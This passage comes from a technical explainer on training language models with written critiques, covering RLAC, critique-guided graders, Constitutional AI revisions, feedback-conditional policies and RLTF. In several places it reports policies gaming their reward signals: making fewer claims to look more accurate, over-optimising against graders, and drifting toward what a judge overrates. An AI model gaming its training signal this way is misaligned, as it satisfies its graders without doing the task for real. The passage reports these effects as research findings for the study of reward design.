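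Training the critic along with the policy was important. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in a test with a smaller model, the share of correct claims was about as high as with a trained critic (0.825 against 0.817), but the policy achieved this by making fewer claims. The number of correct claims in its biographies fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, whereas with the trained critic it rose to 21.6. The validator also has to be reliable. When the researchers replaced its answers with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

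Wu and colleagues expect the method to work for stories but haven't tested it on any. As with planted errors, a validator could check a story's continuity but not whether its ending is flat. Even with biographies, the critic identifies the false claim, but the policy's training signal indicates only that something was wrong.

### A yes-or-no judge for greetings

A more accurate judge can be useful even if its score is very coarse. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write Chinese greetings for festivals and occasions such as buying a new car. They compared two rewards that were both produced with the help of written critiques.

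The first reward comes from an ordinary reward model. Its training data came from a debate in which one AI agent argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a judge weighed the arguments, and a further agent reviewed the decision. This process produced 7,896 preference pairs. Without the agent that argued against the greetings, the system accepted all of them, and without the agent that argued for them, it recognised only 7% of the good ones.

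The other reward comes from a judge that answers 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. A second model generates bad greetings meant to pass as good ones. Whenever the judge makes a mistake, a third model analyses it and writes advice for improving the judge's instructions, such as telling it to pay more attention to emotional flatness. On 2,000 greetings that the team labelled by how often users clicked on and copied them, this judge was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% without the written advice. It was still lenient, accepting about 27% of the poor greetings.

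People then rated the greetings that each policy wrote.

| Training | Good greetings, common occasions | Good greetings, other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitating examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Imitating examples, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Imitating examples, then yes-or-no judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Yes-or-no judge alone | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge gives clearly better results, but the two best policies are only 0.4 and 1.2 points apart. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests each was calculated from 500 greetings. If so, the gaps amount to two and six greetings, which could easily be chance. The judge has a clearer practical advantage in that it worked without any examples to imitate, whereas training with the reward model alone didn't converge.

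Greetings are short, so a yes-or-no reward may work better for them than for stories. The judge also accepted 96.6% of the trained policy's greetings for common occasions. At that rate, about three quarters of groups of eight greetings would have identical rewards and give no training signal.

### Expert comments that rewrite the grader's instructions

The judges described so far learned from a fixed set of labels or from a validator. Human experts could supply better criticism of stories, but they can't read every rollout. Ye and Benton (2026) therefore had a cheap model grade the rollouts and occasionally used an expert's critiques to correct the grader. Their paper, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, came out of Stanford University and Anthropic.

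The policy was Qwen3-8B, which wrote stories of about 1,000 words from a short topic suggestion. The grader was another copy of Qwen3-8B. Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, in place of a human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of a story and then scored it from 0 to 100. One cycle of their method goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
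2. A strong model reads ten of these stories with the expert's critiques and the grader's own assessments. It writes a rubric that should bring the grader closer to the expert, and the rubric becomes the grader's new prompt. The program produces 20 such prompts.
3. The program tests each prompt on 800 stories that the expert has scored and keeps the three whose scores agree best with the expert's.
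4. The policy trains on the grader's scores for 50 steps. The grader assesses each story six times, and the program averages the results.
5. The expert scores 100 fresh stories. If the average has not dropped by more than one standard deviation, the policy trains for another 50 steps. If it has, the policy is over-optimising, and the cycle starts again with new critiques.

To measure agreement in the third step, the program compares the advantages that the grader and the expert would give to stories for the same prompt, and averages the correlation over prompts. This is the right quantity to compare because GRPO trains on advantages. If the policy shifts its probabilities in proportion to the grader's advantages $A_{\text{grader}}$, the expected change in the expert's score $R_{\text{expert}}$ is roughly proportional to

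$$\mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{expert}} \, A_{\text{grader}}]$$

so a positive correlation should mean that training helps. In practice, this estimate was too optimistic. It often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because a policy can suddenly start to write incoherent or overlong stories.

Ye and Benton measured success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. That policy gained 39 points, but training it required on the order of 100,000 scored stories. A method that gains half of those 39 points closes 50% of the gap.

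| How the expert's critiques reached the grader | Share of the gap closed | Expert samples |
|---|---|---|
| They didn't, and the grader kept its original prompt | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| As a rubric for all stories | Up to 35% | About 3,000, or 50 times fewer than direct training |
| As graded examples for each topic | About 35% | About 5,000 |
| By fine-tuning the grader on a small set of critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer than direct training |
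| By fine-tuning the grader on a large set of critiques | 100% | 3 times fewer than direct training |

The rubrics raised the expert's score by up to 14 points, compared with 3 for the uncorrected grader. Almost all of this gain came before the second rewriting of the prompt. After that, the grader gave nearly every story a high score, and new rubrics no longer helped much. Most of the 3,000 expert samples went into choosing between prompts and checking for over-optimisation, and only a small part went into writing the rubrics. Asking the expert about the stories the grader was least certain or most wrong about worked no better than choosing stories at random.

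Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights instead of its prompt. The grader learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and the expert writes critiques of new stories every few hundred steps. When Ye and Benton restarted the policy from the beginning, graders from the second and third rounds could close the whole gap, but a grader trained only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories could not.

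They also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the most successful version. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round, but a grader trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. This is the best evidence that the text of a critique can improve a score, since the expert and the amount of data stayed the same. However, the score-only grader output a number without writing anything first, so some of the difference may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from what the critiques said.

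In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety research. Rubrics did no better than the grader's original prompt, while fine-tuning closed the whole gap with a tenth as many expert samples. A rubric may mostly repeat criteria that a capable grader already applies.

The results depend on Claude Opus 4.1, which both provided the training feedback and evaluated the results, and no people read the stories. Critiquing 3,000 samples would also be a lot of work for a human expert. If each story were 1,000 words long, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 200 hours, not counting the time to write comments. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably.

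### Use by AI companies

Companies can adopt these methods easily because a score derived from a critique can be added to any other score. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues describes work that used an answer key for questions with one solution and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. In that work, the mixture beat either reward alone. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key, for example by penalising a faulty step in a mathematical argument that reaches the right number.

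Researchers at Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and Scale AI took part in the studies above, but this doesn't show that their companies train released products this way. The evidence is more direct for the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Ye and Benton list its 2025 technical report on the Kimi K2 model among the works that use rubrics to improve a model's judgments and the rewards based on them.

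## Revising with critiques and fine-tuning on the revisions

A more accurate score still leaves the policy to find the fix by trial and error. Developers can instead have a model carry out the critique's advice and then train the policy on the corrected text. For the library article, the steps would be:

1. The policy drafts the summary that gives low use as the only reason for the closure and invents angry residents.
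2. A judge writes the critique, which asks for the roof repair and the date and wants the second sentence cut.
3. A model reads the article, the draft and the critique, and writes several revisions. One of them begins, "The council will close the Mill Street library in March because visits have fallen and the roof needs £400,000 of repairs."
4. A judge picks the best revision, or keeps the draft if no revision improves on it.
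5. The developers fine-tune the policy to write the chosen text when it sees only the article.

The last step is plain imitation. For a prompt $x$ and a chosen text $y^+$ with tokens $y^+_1, y^+_2, \dots$, the training loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y^+_t \mid x,\, y^+_1, \dots, y^+_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for each token. The critique doesn't appear in the formula, because the policy has to learn to write the better summary at the first attempt. The draft doesn't appear either, so the loss never directly tells the policy that the angry residents were a mistake.

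Developers can keep the draft and train on the pair instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Wu and colleagues used in RLAC, does this with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y^-$ is the draft, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the revision becomes more likely relative to the draft. This loss works well for drafts and revisions because they often start with the same words. Both library summaries open with "The council will close the Mill Street library", so those tokens add the same amount to both halves of the formula and cancel, and training acts only from the first changed word onwards.

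### Imitation learning from language feedback

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on revised summaries of 100 Reddit posts, one for each post. An OpenAI model summarised the posts, the researchers wrote comments on the summaries, and the same model produced 20 revisions of each summary. A program then converted the comments and revisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and for each summary it kept the revision closest to the comment.

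In a test on 100 new posts, people preferred this model's summaries over summaries written by Reddit users 51% of the time. For a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries, the figure was 44%, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap may be due to chance. The revising also needed a very large model. When the researchers asked models to remove particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, while the next largest version did so less than 9% of the time.

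A year later, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with up to 5,000 posts and hired annotators to describe the most important fault in each summary. The annotators' comments were more varied than the researchers' own, and choosing the revision most similar to the comment no longer beat choosing at random. The team instead asked a model whether each revision incorporated the feedback and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". People preferred that revision to a random one 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time.

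| Source of the summary | Preferred to a human-written summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on revisions, best of 64 attempts | 50.8% |

The human summaries were a harder test this time, since people preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries in 72% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on revisions scored 2.4 points higher than fine-tuning on human summaries, but each figure had a standard error of 1.7 points, so this is weak evidence that revisions work better. With only 100 comments, the method did worse than the model that wrote the drafts, so the earlier success didn't repeat. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that their own comments in 2022 worked better because those comments often stated what the summary should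 contain.

For the last row, a reward model trained on people's comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries. This selection contributed more than the revisions did. Picking the best of 64 summaries from the model that wrote the drafts, without fine-tuning it, beat every fine-tuned model that wrote a single summary. Each kind of feedback still seems to add something, because the combination did better than either alone.

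The 2023 study also measured how much the comments helped. People preferred a revision to its draft 59% of the time when the model revised without a comment, 64% when it had read one, and 69% when the team chose among five such revisions. Even the chosen revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint only 57% of the time, so more than two in five of the texts the policy learned to imitate may have kept the fault the comment described.

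### Revisions in Constitutional AI

Annotators are expensive, and Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their data and evaluations. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had the model write the critiques as well as the revisions. They gave a model trained only to be helpful 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Another model had written about three quarters of these prompts. For each answer, they picked one of 16 principles at random and had the model criticise the answer according to that principle, then rewrite it. Four successive rounds of this produced about 730,000 revisions. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

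The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions further raised the harmlessness score from a reward model trained on people's judgements, but lowered the helpfulness score. The principles covered only harm, so nothing in the critiques directed the model to preserve other qualities. Revising stories only for continuity could remove their humour in the same way.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking models to revise their answers without them. Critiques helped small models but made hardly any difference with large ones. The researchers found that many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. A capable model can work out most of what it needs to do from a request to remove harmful content, but much less from a request to make a story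 better, which may be why critiques clearly helped in Kim and colleagues' writing experiments.

The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful model but more harmful than one trained by reinforcement learning on people's labels. Reinforcement learning in the second stage then improved it a good deal. Bai and colleagues intended the revisions mainly as preparation for that stage, since a policy that already gives some harmless answers doesn't have to discover them by chance. Revised summaries could help in the same way. A few hundred of them could get a policy to start mentioning the kind of fact it had always left out, such as the roof repair.

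### Preference pairs for summaries

*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compares training by imitation with training on preference pairs. Its feedback consists of scores rather than written critiques, and its pairs are summaries of the same document by different models, not a draft and its revision. The experiment is still relevant to choosing between the two kinds of training.

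Thirteen models summarised 14,000 documents, from news to medical papers. For the most detailed feedback, Llama 3 70B checked each sentence against the document and each key fact against the summary. This gave three percentages: the share of sentences that were faithful to the document, the share of key facts covered, and the share of sentences that carried a key fact. In each training pair, the preferred summary had to average at least 80%, and the rejected one had to score at least 20 points lower. The team trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the resulting 92,000 pairs. For imitation, they fine-tuned the same model on one summary per document.

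| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.696 |
| Imitating human summaries | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.516 |
| Imitating the highest-scoring model summary | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| Preference pairs | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.691 |

The last column measures how much a summary uses new phrases instead of copying sentences from the document. Imitation increased copying even when the team chose the best available summaries. The team attributes this to imitation having only one model answer per document, whereas the pairs give the policy several acceptable summaries and some poor ones.

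The pairs also gave the policy more data, which explains at most part of the difference. With 13,000 pairs, fewer than the number of documents, the policy averaged 0.707 on the first three measures, compared with 0.672 for imitating the highest-scoring summaries. People who checked 70 summaries per model confirmed that the pairs had improved the policy on all three measures, but they didn't check the models trained by imitation.

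The quality of the pairs depends on the feedback used to make them. When Llama 3 8B gave each summary a single overall score, training on the resulting pairs made the policy slightly worse. A single score from the 70-billion-parameter model helped, but nearly all the summaries it preferred came from large language models, and three quarters of those it rejected came from older programs. Training on such pairs mostly teaches the policy to avoid faults it doesn't have. Pairs of a draft and its revision would avoid this problem, because the policy wrote the rejected text itself.

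Editing can also produce pairs that don't improve a model. The team tried an existing set of 5,000 pairs in which a model had altered the facts in good summaries to make bad ones. Training on this set lowered the average from 0.632 to 0.624, while training on 5,000 of the team's own pairs raised it to 0.702. The edited pairs all came from clinical texts, which may be why they didn't help with news or meetings.

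Kim and colleagues (2026) used revisions for training on open-ended writing. Their TAISCORE critic led to better revisions and a better policy.

### Revising without training

A model can also revise its output when someone uses it, without any change to its weights. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, and repeats this as often as the user likes. Improving a thousand stories this way means running the critiques and revisions a thousand times. Errors can also build up, because the model may keep following its own mistaken comments.

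Feedback Descent, which Stanford AI Lab presented in November 2025, adds a memory and a selection step. An evaluator, which may be a language model, a program or a person, comments on each candidate. The system keeps a small set of the best candidates so far. An editor model reads this set and all the comments collected, then proposes a new candidate. A bad revision does less damage than in Self-Refine because it doesn't enter the set. The researchers report improvement over up to 1,000 rounds.

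One of their examples concerns two molecules that might bind to a protein. The first has better overall properties as a drug but binds weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that the second molecule has. An editor that reads the reports on both molecules can propose the first molecule with an amine added.

For several target proteins, the method found molecules that matched or beat the best in a database of 260,000 compounds. It also improved drawings stored as code. After five rounds, they were reliably better than drawings by a model that was just given the judge's instructions. On four tasks that involved improving a prompt, the method did about as well as GEPA, a leading method for this, and better than GRPO.

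GEPA is an evolutionary method. It keeps a population of prompts, has a language model alter and combine them using written feedback, and selects the better ones. Improving a prompt resembles training in that the user runs the search once and can then apply the result to every new article. But a prompt can hold only so much advice, and the underlying model may not be able to follow all of it.

None of these tests involved stories or summaries. A simulator can measure how well a molecule binds, so a misleading comment soon shows up as a poor result. With a story, the same judge may both write the comments and select which candidates survive, so over a thousand rounds the editor's revisions could drift toward whatever that judge overrates.

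### Scores against comments on a writing task

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested whether a model that revises without training needs comments. They prompted the model with its earlier attempts, each with a score, and alternately asked for something completely different and for the best possible answer. The model had to infer what the high-scoring attempts had in common.

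In the writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in a given, unrelated sentence. It also scored the coherence of each attempt from 1 to 10. After 50 rounds on 100 such tasks, a judge model preferred the score-based method's passages to Self-Refine's 86% of the time, with a correction for length. Over another 50 rounds, coherence kept improving with the score-based method, but with Self-Refine it levelled off and then got worse.

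This result is weaker evidence that numbers beat words than it first seems, because the Self-Refine model never saw the coherence scores. The two methods therefore differed in the information they used as well as in its form. Another method, Reflexion, had the model write comments based on the scores, and the score-based method beat it only 59% of the time. The advantage over Self-Refine also shrank with other models. The score-based method won 54% to 46% with Qwen3-32B in its ordinary mode, and Self-Refine was slightly ahead with Microsoft's Phi-4.

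The same weakness is clearer in a second experiment. GPT-4.1 mini had to guess the abstracts of 30 new papers from their titles, and the score was the share of the real abstract's words that it recovered. After 200 rounds, it reached 0.59 with scores, while Self-Refine stopped at 0.45. The scores were computed from the real abstract, but in Self-Refine the model commented on its own guesses without having seen it. A critic that had read the abstract could have supplied the missing words in one comment.

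The team's best evidence for scores comes from ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, because the models that wrote comments also saw the game's rewards. The score-based method reached 88 points out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 74 for Reflexion. But the game's rewards are reliable, and a model's comments on its own play add no information to them. The study shows that a model can learn a surprising amount from numbers in its prompt, but it doesn't compare a well-informed critique with a score from the same judge.

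### Asking for the output that would earn praise

To compare critiques with scores in training, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, had GPT-5-nano write a critique and give a score for the same answers. They then trained one model on the critiques and others on the scores. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, treats a critique as a label for the output it describes and needs no revisions.

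1. The policy answers a set of prompts, and a judge critiques the answers, good and bad.
2. The developers place each critique before its prompt and fine-tune the policy to produce the answer that received it.
3. The policy now receives new prompts with praise in front, such as "accurate and clear", and writes answers meant to deserve it.
4. The judge critiques these answers afresh, and the policy trains on them with their actual critiques as labels. The last two steps then repeat.

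The fourth step corrects the policy's errors about which answers get praised. If the policy is asked for a clear answer and writes a muddled one, the new label describes that answer as muddled.

In the ideal case, the second step leads to a policy that follows Bayes' rule. For an output $y$ and a critique $c$,

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and the last term is the probability that the judge would write $c$ about $y$. Suppose the policy mentions the roof repair in 20% of its library summaries. The judge calls 90% of those summaries complete, and makes the same mistake about 10% of the others. Among summaries that earn the word "complete", the share with the roof repair is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Asking for a complete summary would therefore raise the share from 20% to 69%.

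Luo and colleagues also prove that, for a given piece of praise, this policy is the best solution to a reinforcement learning problem with a penalty for drift, in which the reward is $\log p(c \mid x, y)$, the log-probability that the judge would write that praise. In theory, asking for praise therefore has the same effect as raising that reward. For example, if the judge calls padded summaries thorough, asking for a thorough summary also encourages padding.

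They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and on questions from several other fields.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques as labels, first two steps only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques as labels, all steps | 38.7% | 47.8% |

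The full method did about as well as the best method that used scores. This suggests that written critiques can replace scores in training without hurting performance, at least where answers are right or wrong. Luo and colleagues overstate their case when they describe the method as free of verifiers, scores and data filtering. They discarded problems on which all eight of the model's answers were right or all were wrong, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as praise.

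The policy learned what the critiques meant. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when the researchers asked for an answer that would earn full praise, and 17.1% when they asked for one that a judge would call incoherent. Training on bad answers therefore didn't make the good ones worse, since the labels let the policy tell them apart. The critiques needn't be very polished either. Training on casual comments like an ordinary user's, instead of a professional reviewer's, lowered the mathematics score by 2.5 points.

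When the requests included praise for being concise, the policy wrote shorter answers, the judge confirmed that they were concise, and training on them made the next answers shorter still. The researchers had to remove comments about length to keep the training stable. They didn't test the method on stories or summaries. Removing those comments would be an obstacle for summaries, because brevity is part of what makes a summary good.

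### What a policy can learn from bad revisions

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. When the policy trains only on finished revisions, the risk is that the model writing those revisions follows a wrong critique. If that model changes the library's closing date to April because a critique mistakenly asked for it, the policy learns to contradict its source.

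The selection step can make this worse. Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 method kept the revision most likely to have incorporated the feedback, so among five revisions it would tend to favour one that says "April" over one that doesn't follow the bad advice. A safer test is to give a judge the article, with the draft and revisions in random order and without the critique, and ask which version is best. The judge can then keep the draft when the critique was wrong. The judge should be a different model from the critic, because the critic might misread the article the same way again.

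Keeping only good revisions biases the training set toward articles that are easy to summarise, because an example is dropped when all its revisions fail. It also leaves the policy with no examples of failure to learn from. Training on preference pairs uses failures by making them less likely, and training a feedback-conditional policy uses them by labelling them.

Revised texts can also be too far from what the policy would write. During fine-tuning, the policy predicts each word of a revision after reading the revision's earlier words. When it is used, it has to continue its own sentences, including any mistakes, and imitation gives it no practice at recovering from them. This may partly explain why imitating human summaries lowered faithfulness in the summarisation study by Song and colleagues. Revisions by a similar model should be easier to learn from. Scheurer and colleagues found in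 2023 that GPT-3 could predict the revisions better than the human summaries, even before training on either. Yet they were surprised to find that training on the revisions moved the model further from its starting point than training on the human summaries did.

A revision may also contain information that the policy didn't have. If the critique mentions that the Mill Street library opened in 1911, which isn't in the article, and the reviser adds the date to the summary, the policy learns to state opening years that its articles don't give, and it will have to make one up for the next library. Developers can prevent this by checking every fact in a revised summary against the source before training on it, but they can't do this for stories, which have no source.

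If the policy writes new drafts after each round of training, the critiques stay focused on its current faults. Imitation learning from language feedback allows this, although the main results in the 2023 study came from a single round. Even with new drafts, the policy trains on the reviser's sentences instead of its own.

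## Adding critiques to the reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning can use critiques while the policy trains on its own drafts. For each prompt, the policy writes a draft, a judge critiques it, the policy revises it, and the judge scores both versions before the policy learns from the revision. The critiques always address the current policy's faults.

Critiques are available during training but usually not afterwards. Someone who asks for a summary of the library article doesn't want to wait for a judge's comments and a second attempt, so the critiques used in training have to improve the model's first draft. Song and colleagues call this setting RL from Text Feedback (RLTF) and propose two methods for it.

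### Why rewarding the second draft mainly teaches revision

The obvious approach treats the draft, critique and revision as one conversation and uses GRPO to raise the total reward. Let $x_0$ be the original prompt, $y_0$ the first draft and $c_0$ the critique. The policy reads all three as a longer prompt $x_1$ and writes the revision $y_1$. The draft earns reward $r_0$ and the revision earns $r_1$. GRPO raises the average of $r_0 + r_1$, but users benefit only from a higher $r_0$.

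The update for the revision changes $\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, the probability of the revision given the critique. The policy can learn to add the roof repair in response to a critique and still leave it out of every first draft. The first draft also gets credit for the revision that follows. A draft that scores 4 followed by a revision that scores 9 has the same total as a draft that scores 6 followed by a revision that scores 7, so GRPO treats the two drafts as equally good.

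Song and colleagues found this pattern on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. After training on both attempts, the policy got 63.6% of second attempts right but only 35.2% of first attempts, slightly below the 37.3% from ordinary GRPO on single attempts. For stories, second drafts scored 8.02 out of 10, but first drafts scored 6.41, below the 6.83 from training on single drafts. Learning to revise sometimes improves first attempts too, since the same weights produce both versions. On a puzzle about distances in a grid of ones and zeros, training on both attempts raised first-attempt accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

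### Self-distillation (RLTF-SD)

In the first method, the policy learns to write its own revision in response to the original prompt, without the critique. One step for a single prompt works like this:

1. The policy writes eight drafts, and the judge scores and critiques each one.
2. The policy revises each draft after reading its critique. The instructions tell it to write a fresh answer that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt.
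3. The judge scores the revisions.
4. The program subtracts the mean score of the first drafts from each revision's score.
5. The program makes each revision more or less likely as a reply to the original prompt, in proportion to this difference. It also makes the ordinary GRPO updates for both versions.

With $N$ drafts whose mean reward is $\bar r_0$, the new part of the update is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_1^i - \bar r_0)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1^i \mid x_0)$$

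where $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the policy's weights that most increases the probability of the revision. Suppose four library summaries score 7, 6, 6 and 5, and their revisions score 8, 8, 8 and 5. The mean of the first drafts is 6, so three revisions get +2 and the fourth gets −1. The policy learns to write the first three and to avoid the fourth. Imitating only the successful revisions, as in fine-tuning, would ignore the fourth, and this did worse in Song and colleagues' tests on puzzles and mathematics.

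### Which mean to subtract

GRPO would normally subtract the mean of the revisions themselves. To see why this fails, it helps to start with why subtracting a mean is allowed at all. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_0)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x_0) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x_0) = 0$$

Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged and can make it less noisy, provided that the number doesn't depend on the output being scored. The mean reward of the first drafts meets this condition because the policy writes them before it revises. The mean reward of the revisions includes the revision being scored, so subtracting it multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of revisions in the group. With eight revisions, the expected update is one eighth smaller, which a higher learning rate can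 make up for.

The serious problem is that the revisions often tie and give no update. If each of eight revisions has a 95% chance of passing a pass-or-fail test, the chance that all eight pass is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. This happens more often as the critiques work better. If the program instead subtracts the mean score of the eight first drafts, and two of those drafts passed, each successful revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. This signal fades only as the first drafts improve.

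A judge's scores from 1 to 10 are less likely to all be equal, but they have a milder form of the same weakness. If four revisions score 8, 8, 8 and 7, subtracting their mean leaves the last one with −0.75, even if it is better than every first draft.

A third option is to subtract the score of each revision's own draft. Song and colleagues rejected this because a single draft's score is noisier than the mean of eight. It also gives no credit to a good revision of a good draft. Ignoring a small correction, the variance of the difference is

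$$\text{Var}(r_1) + \frac{\text{Var}(r_0)}{N} \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Var}(r_1) + \text{Var}(r_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_0, r_1)$$

for the mean of the first drafts and for the revision's own draft, respectively. The second can be smaller only if the scores of drafts and revisions rise and fall together. They do so weakly in puzzles, where critiques mostly rescue failed attempts. A revised story usually keeps much of its draft, so the choice may be closer there, but the comparisons of different baselines covered only Knights and Knaves and mathematics.

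### Why the method drops importance weights

The policy writes its revisions after reading a critique, but the update concerns what it would write without one. The standard correction is to multiply each revision's contribution by an *importance weight*, $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$. The average reward then becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_1)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x_0)}{\pi(y \mid x_1)}\,r(y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x_0)\,r(y)$$

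which is exactly the average reward of a first draft. The method would follow the right objective while learning from revisions.

In practice, the weights are far too noisy, because each one is a product over all the tokens in a text. On the 2024 AIME problems, the log-probabilities with and without the critique differed by an average of 0.13 per token, or about 14% in probability. Over a whole solution, the average difference was 142, or a factor of about $10^{62}$ in probability. With weights this extreme, most revisions have almost no effect on the update, and a very rare one can dominate it. Song and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the weights, but training remained unstable, so they set every weight to 1.

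Leaving out the weights makes the update biased. It also undoes part of the argument for subtracting the first drafts' mean, since that argument relied on the weights. Without them, revisions mostly get positive values because they usually beat the drafts, and the method becomes close to imitation, with the most improved revisions counting most. The evidence for this design is that it worked better in the experiments, because the proof covers only a version with weights.

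Setting every weight to 1 lets the policy learn texts it would rarely have written, such as a first summary that mentions the roof repair. It also removes a safeguard against facts that only the critique supplied, such as the library's opening year. A revision that includes such a fact would otherwise get a tiny weight, because the policy is very unlikely to write it from the article alone. Without that safeguard, only a lower score from the judge would keep the policy from learning it.

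### Feedback modelling (RLTF-FM)

The second method trains the policy to predict the critique. The program shows it the prompt and its draft, asks for a critique, and adds this loss to the GRPO objective for both versions:

$$-\lambda \log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)$$

The training program multiplies the prediction loss, $-\log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)$, by $\lambda$, which sets how much the prediction counts, and subtracts the result from the reward objective. Song and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2.

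The prediction loss can improve the policy's drafts indirectly, because the same weights write the drafts and the critiques. To predict that a judge will object to the angry residents in a draft, the policy has to detect that the article doesn't mention them, and it may then use the same information when it writes.

A critique also provides a target for every token, even when all the drafts fail and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. For a simplified model early in training, Song and colleagues prove that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect, but they don't prove that these changes raise the reward. If the judge is biased, the policy also learns to reproduce the judge's biased comments.

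A policy trained this way can critique and revise its own work when no judge is available. In tests on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy improved with up to five rounds of self-critique and revision, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. In mathematics, rewarding the policy for critiques that led to good revisions added little until the researchers also trained it to predict the judge's critiques.

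### Results on writing, puzzles and mathematics

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. For creative writing, Song and colleagues trained the policy on LitBench and tested it on LitBench's test prompts and on WritingBench, whose thousand tasks also include business, legal and academic writing. The table gives scores out of 10 for first drafts. Feedback Descent improves the prompt instead of the policy's weights.

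| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO on single drafts | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO on drafts and revisions | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Feedback Descent | 8.25 | 5.30 |
| RLTF-SD | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| RLTF-FM | 8.40 | 6.39 |

RLTF-SD scored highest on both tests. On LitBench, its first drafts scored 8.80, while GRPO on drafts and revisions scored only 8.02 on second drafts written after a critique. Reading a critique raised RLTF-SD's score only to 9.20, so its first drafts already had most of what the critiques could add.

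Feedback Descent's results suggest that much of the improvement on LitBench came from learning what the judge scores highly. Using a prompt developed with only 20 training examples, it came within 0.15 points of RLTF-FM on LitBench, but it scored below the untrained policy on WritingBench. RLTF-SD's gain over the untrained policy also fell from 4.60 points on LitBench to 1.00 on WritingBench, which used different tasks and a different judge. RLTF-FM led GRPO on drafts and revisions by only 0.10 points there, which could easily be chance.

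On tasks with an answer key, RLTF-FM usually did better than RLTF-SD. The next table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct. The two figures for each mathematics test come from training on two problem sets, DAPO and DeepMath.

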